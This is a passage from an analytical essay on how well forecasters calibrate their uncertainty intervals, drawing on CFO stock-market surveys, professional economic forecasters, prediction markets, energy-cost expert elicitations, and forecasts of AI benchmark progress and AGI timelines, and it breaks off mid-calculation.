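| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Expected volatility below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Expected volatility above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The top row looks like the pattern for intervals that are too narrow, with little sign of bias. If the executives had been calibrated, 10% of the outcomes would have fallen below their intervals and 10% above. The calm period looks different because shares did better than the executives expected, but it covers only a single stretch of rising prices.

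#### How strong is the evidence?

If the 13,346 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be about 0.4 percentage points. After allowing for overlapping years, Ben-David and colleagues put it at 7.8 points, nearly 19 times as large. The sample therefore measures the hit rate about as precisely as 38 independent forecasts would. The estimate would be even less precise if all the executives gave the same interval, because they would then all hit or all miss in each quarter.

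Even so, 36.6% is more than five standard errors below 80%. The usual correction for overlap can understate the standard error when a sample covers only ten years, but the true error would have to be almost three times the estimate before 80% became plausible. The plausible values run from about 21% to 52%, a range too wide to treat 36% as a constant of human nature. A Japanese study cited by Ben-David and colleagues found 36.3% for chief executives' one-year forecasts between 2000 and 2011, but the close match is partly coincidence, and the two samples share most of the same decade.

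A comparison with history points the same way without using the outcomes of that decade alone:

| | Executives, one year | S&P 500, 1950–2011 | Executives, ten-year average | S&P 500, 1950–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −2.7% | −13.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Average | 5.8% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 90th percentile | 11.8% | 28.8% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| Width of 80% interval | 14.5 points | 42.2 points | 9.4 points | 12.4 points |

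Someone who knew nothing about the coming year could have used the historical range of 42.2 points. A narrower range would have made sense if the executives could predict the market, but Ben-David and colleagues found no significant relationship between the executives' average forecast and the return that followed. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecast, the executives' intervals, which had 36.3% coverage, would need to be 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. The average interval would then be about 39 points wide, close to the historical range.

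The executives did better over ten years when compared with history, though 1950 to 2011 contains only six separate decades. They seem to have adjusted too little for the fact that a ten-year average return varies much less than a single year's return. The historical one-year range was 3.4 times as wide as the ten-year range, but the executives' one-year interval was only 1.5 times as wide as their ten-year interval.

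#### Could they have misunderstood the question?

The survey already asked about each bound separately, which made people less overconfident in Soll and Klayman's experiments. To check whether the executives were generally weak with numbers, the researchers asked them in early 2011 to work out, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. The answer is 20, and 54% answered between 19 and 21. Executives whose answers were further off did not give significantly narrower intervals for the stock market.

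Executives who gave narrow intervals also tended to keep giving them. The researchers took pairs of answers that the same executive gave at least a year apart and compared them with the VIX, an index of how volatile option traders expect the market to be. If an executive's first interval implied less volatility than the VIX, there was a 98.3% chance that the later one would too. When the survey asked in 2007 about returns on the firm's own investments, executives with narrow intervals for the stock market tended to give narrow ones for those as well.

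*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) later followed individual executives over a longer record. The executives widened their intervals after a miss, but not by enough to become well calibrated.

#### Which bound moved?

In a 2010 working paper with the same title, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used 37 surveys and found a hit rate of 33%. They reported that after poor stock market returns, executives lowered their lower bounds and left their upper bounds almost unchanged. This widened the intervals, and the researchers concluded that calibration improved.

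The 2013 version relates the average bounds to both the past year's return and the current VIX, and reaches a different conclusion about the cause. A 10-point rise in the VIX was associated with a drop of about 2.3 points in the lower bound and almost no change in the upper bound. With the VIX included, past returns had no detectable effect on either one-year bound. The VIX usually jumps when share prices fall, so a comparison with past returns alone would pick up some of its effect. The later result is the better guide, although it is hard to separate the two effects completely with 40 overlapping observations.

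Both versions report that the executives saw trouble as a reason to lower the bottom of the range but not to raise the top. They were right to lower the bottom, but they should also have raised the top, because 36.2% of outcomes in the more volatile quarters landed above the interval as markets rebounded further than the executives had thought likely.

They also moved the lower bound too little. According to the 2013 estimates, when the VIX doubles from 20 to 40, the average interval grows by a third, from about 14 points to 19. An interval proportional to expected volatility would double. So coverage was worst when uncertainty was high, the opposite of what the working paper had suggested. A panel's organisers therefore can't assume that intervals that widen in a crisis are wide enough, since the risk may have grown faster.

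### The professional forecasters

Professional economic forecasters do better than finance chiefs forecasting the stock market, although growth and inflation are also easier to predict. The economic forecasters' record depends heavily on how far ahead they forecast.

Giordani and Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation forecast uncertainty*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2001 and concluded that the panelists underestimated the uncertainty of inflation. Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty—Ex Ante and Ex Post*, found the same fault in US forecasts made a year or more ahead, but at short horizons forecasters expected larger errors than they made. Glas and Hartmann's comparison of rounders and non-rounders is consistent with this pattern. For the euro area, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2014), in *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?*,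 found clear evidence of overconfidence, with outcomes often falling in ranges to which a forecaster had assigned zero probability.

#### A habit of standard widths

One simple explanation is that forecasters don't narrow their distributions enough as the date approaches. Suppose a panelist always gives an 80% interval 3 points wide for growth in a given calendar year. Two years ahead, her errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and her intervals contain the outcome 55% of the time. Near the end of the year, when most of the data are in, the standard deviation is half a point, and her intervals contain the outcome 99.7% of the time.

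If an analyst makes equal numbers of forecasts at the two horizons, her overall coverage is 77%, so she looks almost perfectly calibrated even though none of her intervals had the right width. Studies that pool horizons in different proportions could reach opposite conclusions about the same panelist, which is a good reason to publish coverage for each horizon separately. The finance chiefs seem to have a similar habit, since they gave similar widths for one-year and ten-year returns.

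#### When bins are too coarse

Some of the excess width at short horizons may come from the questionnaire. Late in the year, a well-informed panelist might expect growth of 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the bins are one point wide, she puts almost 99% of her probability between 2% and 3%. An analyst who spreads this evenly across the bin will give her an 80% interval from about 2.1% to 2.9%, which is 0.8 points wide, when her actual 80% interval is only about 0.5 points wide.

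Her apparent 80% interval will contain the outcome about 95% of the time, so the analyst will call her underconfident even though she is perfectly calibrated. The problem disappears at long horizons, where her probability covers several bins. The same method can therefore correctly detect overprecision two years ahead and wrongly report the opposite one quarter ahead. Asking for percentiles at short horizons would avoid the problem. Narrower bins may not help, because panelists tend to fill the same number of bins whatever their width.

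#### Other reasons for disagreement

Studies also differ in whether they test individual panelists' distributions or the average of those distributions. The average is wider than a typical panelist's own distribution, so it may be calibrated, or even too wide, while most panelists are overprecise. A finding about "the survey" could refer to either.

The test period matters at least as much. The same interval width looks too wide when tested on a calm decade and too narrow when the test includes 2009 or the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Such events are rare, and a calibrated panelist's intervals should miss some of them. Because annual forecasts overlap, a survey that began in 1999 provides fewer than 30 separate years for estimating how often the intervals miss. Estimates of euro-area calibration will therefore remain imprecise for a long time, however many distributions the panelists submit.

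Analysts also have to choose which published figure to test against, because statistical agencies revise their estimates of economic growth for years. A forecast made in the fourth quarter may be very close to the first figure and half a percentage point from the final one. Testing against the first figure makes short-horizon intervals more likely to look too wide, while testing against the final one counts revisions as part of the uncertainty. The choice matters much less for euro area consumer prices, because revisions to them are usually small.

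There is good evidence that professional forecasters tend to be overprecise a year or more ahead. The evidence is weaker at short horizons, where coarse bins and later data revisions can change the result. A panel forecasting AI in 2030 and 2040 is closer to the long-horizon case, so the professionals' favorable record on the current quarter is a poor guide to how well calibrated it will be.

### Why yes-or-no forecasts look better

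Crowds that give probabilities for yes-or-no events have a much better reputation for calibration. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and two doctoral students tested their calibration in a 2026 *PNAS* paper, first circulated as *The knowability of the future*. They used about a million resolved contracts and questions in twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) lists the sources as Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts on an event. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens implies a probability of about 60%.

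To test calibration, an analyst groups forecasts by probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. The preprint reports that, overall, events with a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, and that this was true even early in a question's life, when little information was available. Early forecasts were still less accurate than later ones, because a market can be calibrated at 50% long before there is enough information to justify 90%.

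Calibration differed by subject, however. *The researcher who checked a million bets*, an interview with Gilead in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that security events in the study priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Gilead said that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics. Good calibration on most questions can hide a poor record on a smaller subject. If the probabilities for a tenth of the questions are 12 points too high and the rest are exactly right, the average error is only 1.2 points.

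Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similarly varied errors in 327,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the errors depended on both the subject and the time left before the outcome. There are far fewer independent tests than contracts, since a single election can have a contract for every candidate.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. This can be reconciled with Gilead's results. If contracts at 5 cents win 4% of the time, they are only one percentage point away from perfect calibration, but their buyers lose a fifth of their money before fees. For anyone using a market to judge a remote risk, the proportional error matters more than the gap in percentage points.

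#### The same scale for intervals

Each end of an interval is a yes-or-no forecast. A finance chief who gave −3% as the 10th percentile was forecasting a 10% chance of a return below −3%. Across the survey, returns fell below the lower bound 30.5% of the time and above the upper bound 33.2% of the time, although each outcome had a stated probability of 10%. On the scale that Gilead used, these are errors of 20 to 23 points, much larger than the 12 points for security events in Gilead's study.

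The markets and the finance chiefs differed in more than the type of forecast they gave, so comparing them doesn't show that panels should drop intervals and ask for probabilities. A market price combines many traders' views, while the finance chiefs' hit rate describes individuals. Traders can correct a price until the last minute, and many of the contracts settle within days. The finance chiefs answered once, a year in advance, about something that is almost impossible to predict.

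The form of the question may still account for part of the gap. When an organiser asks for the probability that AI will assist more than 30% of work hours, the panelist doesn't have to think of the 30% herself. To give an interval, she must imagine how extreme the outcome could be, and Juslin's experiments suggest that this is harder. But the organiser's threshold may influence her answer, which describes only one point on her distribution.

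Technology forecasts are another reason not to rely on the markets' overall record. According to Blizovsky (2026), in *Study from Tel Aviv University*, the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of election events. But in a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks.

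The organisers of a standing panel could measure the effect of the format directly. For questions that resolve within a year, they could ask a random half of the panelists for 10th and 90th percentiles and the other half for probabilities at several fixed thresholds. Both halves would face the same outcomes, so a bad year for the economy or a surprising new model would affect them equally. The organisers could then convert the probabilities into percentiles, compare the two groups' pinball losses, and count how often the outcome fell in each tail.

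## The record on technology costs, AI capabilities and AI timelines

The longest record of experts' ranges for new technologies comes from energy. Researchers collected at least 25 sets of expert cost forecasts between 2007 and 2016, and the forecasts for several technologies can now be compared with actual costs. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier reviews found many such forecasts seriously overconfident, with outcomes too often outside the ranges. The record on AI is shorter and mostly concerns test scores.

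### Wind power

In 2015 a team led by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked 163 wind specialists to estimate the future levelized cost of electricity from a typical new wind project. Levelized cost is the price per megawatt-hour that a project must earn to cover all its costs, including the return to investors. The specialists gave a median, a low and a high cost for 2020, 2030 and 2050, and the low and high costs formed an 80% interval.

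*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared the experts' forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of wind energy fell by 28% to 36% onshore, depending on the source, and by 28% to 49% offshore. Costs fell below the low estimates of the vast majority of the experts, each of whom had given costs that low less than a 10% chance.

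Onshore and offshore wind depend on many of the same manufacturers and lenders, so the 163 experts were forecasting only one or two independent outcomes. Wiser and colleagues add that five years may be too soon to judge forecasts that run to 2050. But several earlier surveys on solar power also underestimated how fast costs would fall.

The survey had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and in the prices of materials such as steel, both of which fell. Those falls explain only a little of the gap between forecast and actual costs, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Still, an interval that assumes constant interest rates is narrower than a calibrated interval for the actual cost, so a reader who plans with it can expect the actual cost to fall outside it more often than its stated probability implies.

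Changes in the industry caused most of the surprise. Governments began to award contracts by auction, which pushed developers to cut prices, and turbines grew faster than the experts had predicted. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, the typical turbine's capacity had grown by 44% to 48% of the increase the experts expected by 2030.

The more accurate experts had expected lower costs and had left more room between their median and low estimates. For onshore wind, they also tended to know the whole system rather than one component, and to know several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. These comparisons need some caution, because any sharp fall in costs would have made people with low estimates look accurate, whether they had insight or were habitual optimists.

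#### What the experts changed in 2020

The team ran the survey again in 2020 and received 140 responses. The 2015 survey had shown a default figure for the current cost, which most respondents accepted. In 2020 everyone had to supply their own figure, which removed one possible source of bias.

The new forecasts of costs in 2050 were lower in dollars than the old ones, by 43% for onshore wind and 54% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. The experts had corrected the starting cost but expected roughly the same future percentage decline as the experts of 2015 had.

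The experts' median forecast for onshore wind could turn out to be right. It implies that costs will fall by 13% each time the world's total wind capacity doubles, which is within the long-run range of 10% to 20%. Costs fell by 35% to 46% per doubling between 2014 and 2019, and that rate may not last. But the earlier experts relied on much the same long-run rate, so Wiser and colleagues warn that the new ranges may still understate the uncertainty.

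### Experts and trend lines

A formula based on the long-run rate would also have underestimated the fall in wind costs. The figures for 2014 to 2019 imply that onshore capacity grew by about three quarters of a doubling. With costs falling 10% to 20% per doubling, the formula would have predicted a fall of only 8% to 15%, at most about half of the actual fall.

Formulas can still give better ranges. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It produced forecasts as of various past years and compared them with costs in 2019. Some models used Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production. Others used Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

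The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. These were 90% ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by one of the institutes involved. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Yet the forecast medians were too high for five of the six. The models tended to overestimate costs, as the experts did, but their ranges allowed for larger errors.

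A simple calculation shows where a model's width can come from. Suppose a technology costs $100 today. Over the past 20 years the logarithm of its cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An analyst who extends the trend for five years gets:

- median: 100 × exp(−0.5), or about $61
- error from five years of random variation: 0.10 × √5, or 0.22
- error from having estimated the trend from only 20 years: 5 × 0.10/√20, or 0.11
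- combined standard deviation: √(0.22² + 0.11²), or 0.25

The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median, at about $40 and $91. The analyst can calculate this wide range without having to imagine what could bring the cost down to $40. An expert who thinks of a few plausible scenarios may never arrive at a cost that low.

The comparison covers at most ten years and six technologies whose costs tend to move together, and some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. Meng and colleagues therefore don't conclude that models are always better. Models also need data, which an undeployed technology doesn't provide. But the difference in width is likely to persist. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs, across ten technologies, were again generally narrower than the models'.

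One alternative is to ask experts about the technology and calculate the cost with a formula. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then used historical data to convert those ratings into rates of cost reduction. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but very wide ranges would also overlap with actual costs, and the researchers ran the test when the history of all three technologies was already well known.

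### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered both AI and energy. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. They worked in stages and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. The institute reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

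Four of the outcomes concerned AI. The institute's summary of its accuracy study gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
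| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The table allows a rough check of how often participants' intervals contained the outcomes, which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't report. If each figure is the group's probability of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, a figure below 10% means the result was above the group's 90th percentile. An 80% interval would then have contained one of the four results for the superforecasters and three for the experts. The superforecasters' 50% intervals would have missed all four. The experts' would have missed the results for MATH and the Olympiad, and the MMLU result would have been exactly on the boundary.

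The experts' record on these questions is therefore unremarkable, and the superforecasters' is poor. But all four results reflect the same surprise, how quickly language models improved. If the correlation between hits were 0.7, the four questions would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, so a calibrated group could easily do poorly on them by chance.

#### A plateau that wasn't there

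A question about spending shows how people can underestimate AI. Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Rose Hadshar's comparison, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts as $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. The research group Epoch AI put the figure for 2023 at $60 million. If that estimate is right and fits the question's definition, spending had passed the superforecasters' median a year early.

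Some teams had explained why they expected so little growth. One wrote of 2024 that "the costs seem to have flattened out and will be similar to now". Others pointed to tighter budgets at technology companies and a shortage of training data. These were reasonable arguments in 2022, but a forecaster who finds them convincing should still consider how much growth there could be if they were wrong, and set the upper bound high enough to allow for it.

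Participants gave 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for this question. Hadshar used the 5th and 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2050 to infer annual growth of 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. Epoch AI's range, extrapolated from past data, was 34% to 91%. Neither of the tournament's ranges overlaps with Epoch AI's, but they aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament's ranges combine the medians of separate sets of answers and average growth over 26 years, during which a boom could well end.

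#### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology and overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and the experts expected 600,000. The machines captured about 10,000 tonnes.

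Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to provide weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

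### Why errors in both directions call for width

Telling the panel to expect faster progress on every technology would have made the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture even worse, though an analyst who saw only the AI results might give that advice for next time.

Suppose a panelist forecast two quantities for AI and two for climate technology. Progress on both AI questions exceeded her median by 1.5 standard deviations of her forecast, and progress on both climate technology questions fell short by the same amount. Her 80% intervals extend 1.28 standard deviations each way, so all four intervals missed the outcome.

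| Correction | AI errors | Climate errors | Hits out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0 |
| Move every forecast up by 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −2.5, −2.5 | 2 |
| Widen every interval by half | 1.0, 1.0 | −1.0, −1.0 | 4 |

Her average error is zero, so moving all her forecasts in one direction can't help overall. Her errors were typically 1.5 times as large as she expected, so her intervals should have been 1.5 times as wide.

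There is little evidence that a forecast's subject predicts the direction of its error. Experts underestimated progress in wind power and overestimated it in hydrogen, though both are energy technologies. They have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, but some of the results below are exceptions. Until the pattern is clearer, widening the intervals is safer than moving AI forecasts up and climate forecasts down, because wider intervals protect against errors in either direction.

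But no single multiplier will suit every question. The hydrogen medians were wrong by a factor of about two, and the carbon capture medians by 32 or 60. An industry that barely exists can easily miss a target by that much if a few planned plants don't open, so forecasts about it need far wider intervals than forecasts about an established industry.

### An earlier warning from Hypermind

The tournament's participants could have known that forecasters were underestimating AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. He published a review of the first year's results in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was still running. The best score on MATH was then 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that actual performance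 had been in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the AI experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress.

In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one of the forecasters complained that Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation of a forecast. He had noted at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" He estimated a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile, so the cap probably explains only part of the misses.

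### LEAP's first results

LEAP began three years after the tournament, when AI's rapid progress was widely known. Its questions about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon allow an early check of whether forecasters had adjusted to that progress.

#### FrontierMath

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the highest FrontierMath score by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists a score of 40.7% for the end of 2025, more than double the 19% that the panelists saw when they answered. If the institute counts the same result, a panelist's 50% interval contained the outcome only if her 75th percentile was at least 40.7%. Of the invented panelists described earlier, the one whose corrected answers were 19%, 40% and 70% would have had a median only 0.7 percentage points too low, while the one who answered 19%,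 19% and 40% would have missed because her interval ended 0.7 points below the outcome.

The institute may not count the same result. Epoch AI's table gives a starting level of 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, already higher than LEAP's 19%. A record score can't fall over time, so the two surveys must have used different test runs or sets of problems. On a question with a median of 40%, that choice could decide whether an interval contains the result.

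The table comes from another survey, which had asked people to forecast benchmark results for 2025. It is a useful comparison because the median forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament:

| Benchmark | Level when asked | Level after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
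| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If the medians were right and the outcomes independent, at least four of five results would be above the median about 19% of the time, so there is little sign of bias here. Two of the four were also very close to the median. However, these forecasts were for a single year, while the tournament's looked up to three years ahead. Even a "final" score can change, as the post originally gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and a later update changed it by six points.

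#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's panelists did much worse on programming. In the wave from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

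The question concerns the best score, so the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, more than twice the median forecast. The forecast for 2030 can be right only if the best score does not improve for five years. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

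This benchmark is a crude measure. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. When the panelists answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert expected a model to solve about two problems in 2026, so the forecast was about three problems too low.

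The benchmark's operators also change the problems over time. GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025, and the same model might do worse on another. Because only the best score counts, one unusually easy set could determine the result. Panelists who forecast a typical score instead of the highest of several would have guessed too low even if they had judged the models correctly.

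#### METR's time horizon

Before the survey closed, a new result on METR's benchmark came close to the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026. When the wave opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, compared with 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

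The public's median was therefore already too low, and the horizon had less than 10% of the way left to reach the experts' median, with nearly eight months remaining before the question closes at the end of December 2026. If the horizon doubled about every seven months from there, as the experts had expected, it would reach between six and seven hours by the end of the year. It might also stay level for a while, since a single model had just raised it sharply.

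The forecasts also have no single starting date. The known record was 1.5 hours on 21 April, but someone who answered on 10 May could have known that it had doubled. An analyst should separate answers given before 8 May from those given after, or the late ones will make the panel look better informed than it was.

| Question | Survey dates | Median expert | Result so far | Has the date passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
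| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 20 Nov–20 Dec 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030 | 20 Nov–20 Dec 2025 | 33% | At least 33% | No |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 20 Apr–11 May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | No |

The institute's posts on the two waves give only medians for these questions, so an analyst can use them to test the panel's central forecasts but not its intervals. An interval could have contained a LiveCodeBench score of 33% if its upper end was high enough, and checking this requires each panelist's 75th percentile. When a record is still rising, the analyst can so far identify only the intervals that are certain to miss, which are those whose upper end the record has already passed.

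LEAP's question about company values will provide a more direct test. In the same wave as the LiveCodeBench question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. The figure in the third quarter of 2025 was $14.2 million. A result outside the $13 million to $21 million range would be one miss on a 50% interval. It would also be a different kind of evidence from another test score, because it depends on share prices and investors' enthusiasm.

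### Dates for artificial general intelligence

Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything can't yet be checked against outcomes, so commentators often look at how the forecasts change. The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues give the longest series. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the last two surveys, that date moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

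Most of the respondents were different each time, and the dates combine the two framings. The small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had moved towards later dates. Even so, the 2023 jump is too large to dismiss, and it followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers an obvious reason to reconsider.

LEAP's comparison of waves covers AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. The averages rose only slightly, as described earlier, but answers about the most likely outcome changed more. Among experts who took part both times, the share who thought AI most likely to become a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "century" by spring 2026, while the public's answers barely changed.

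#### Why movement isn't a test of calibration

A calibrated panelist changes her forecasts whenever she learns something. Suppose she sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. If she expected to give a higher answer next year, she should raise it now, so the average of the answers she might give next year must also be 40%. Over time her probability will wander until it ends at 0% or 100%. If she starts at probability *p* and uses evidence correctly, the squares of all her changes will add up, on average, to

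*p* × (1 − *p*)

A panelist who starts at 40% should expect the squared changes in her forecast to add up to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, before the question is settled. If she moves from 40% to 55% one year and back to 45% the next, the total so far is 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.0325, about 14% of what she should expect. Swings that look like indecision can therefore be rational, and a panelist who never moves may be ignoring new information.

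The formula does allow a limited test. If a panelist's changes regularly add up to far more than *p*(1 − *p*) across many questions, she is overreacting. If they always go in the same direction, she is probably reacting too slowly. The test requires the same person's probabilities for the same event in every wave, so it doesn't work on a median year from changing groups of people. One move of 13 years also isn't enough to tell whether the response to ChatGPT was sensible or excessive, or whether 2060 or 2047 was the better forecast.

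#### What early milestones can show

A milestone is a nearer event whose result should affect someone's forecast of a distant one. Consider a panelist who sees a 40% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 60% chance that it is on a slow one. She believes the following:

| | Fast path | Slow path | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon reaches eight hours by the end of 2027 | 90% | 30% | 54% |
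| AGI by 2040 | 80% | 20% | 44% |

If the horizon reaches eight hours by the deadline, her probability of the fast path rises to 0.36/0.54, or 67%, and her probability of AGI by 2040 rises to 60%. If it doesn't, those probabilities fall to about 9% and about 25%. If organisers asked for these conditional probabilities in advance, she would have to say what would change her mind. They could then check whether the milestone occurred and whether she revised her forecasts as much as she had said she would.

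The milestone can test her forecast of the benchmark but not her belief that the benchmark has anything to do with AGI, and forecasters disagree sharply about such links. Hadshar put the tournament participants' forecasts of spending and technical progress into an Epoch AI model of "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When the institute asked the participants directly, the superforecasters answered 3.75% and the experts 16%. A forecaster who trusts the model that little could be badly wrong about spending and still see no reason to change her date.

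In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk, so near-term accuracy didn't help identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-term forecasts, because with 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores and would hide a modest correlation.

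The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

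## Making later intervals better calibrated

The easiest way to improve a panel's next set of intervals is to tell its members how the last set turned out. Finance chiefs who saw their forecasts fail adjusted their later intervals, but by far too little.

### Learning from misses

Boutros and colleagues linked individual executives' answers to the CFO survey across years. In 4,643 cases they had an executive's 80% interval for the coming year's return on the S&P 500, the actual return, and the same person's interval from exactly a year later. When the return fell outside the interval, the average executive widened the next one from 12.3 to 14.3 points, still far short of the historical range of about 41 points.

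The response also faded with repeated misses. Executives widened their intervals by 3 points after their first miss and not at all after their ninth. If the response shrank steadily in between, nine misses would widen an interval from 12.3 points to about 26. That estimate leaves out the years in which the interval contained the return, after which executives narrowed the next one by 5.6 points on average. The quarter of executives with the worst early records, who most needed to learn, widened their intervals by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the quarter with the best.

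Some of the widening after a miss may not be learning. Suppose the width of an executive's intervals varies at random between 10 and 20 points. The narrow ones miss more often, and the interval after a narrow one will usually be wider whether or not she noticed the miss. The same effect would make intervals shrink after a hit.

Boutros and colleagues argue that slow learning is what Bayes' rule predicts for people who hold their beliefs firmly. Take an executive who thinks that returns typically land 5.5 points from her forecast, when the true figure is about 17, and who is as sure of this as if she had worked it out from 20 years of data. After one typical year she should revise her figure to

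√[(20 × 5.5² + 17.1²) / 21] ≈ 6.5

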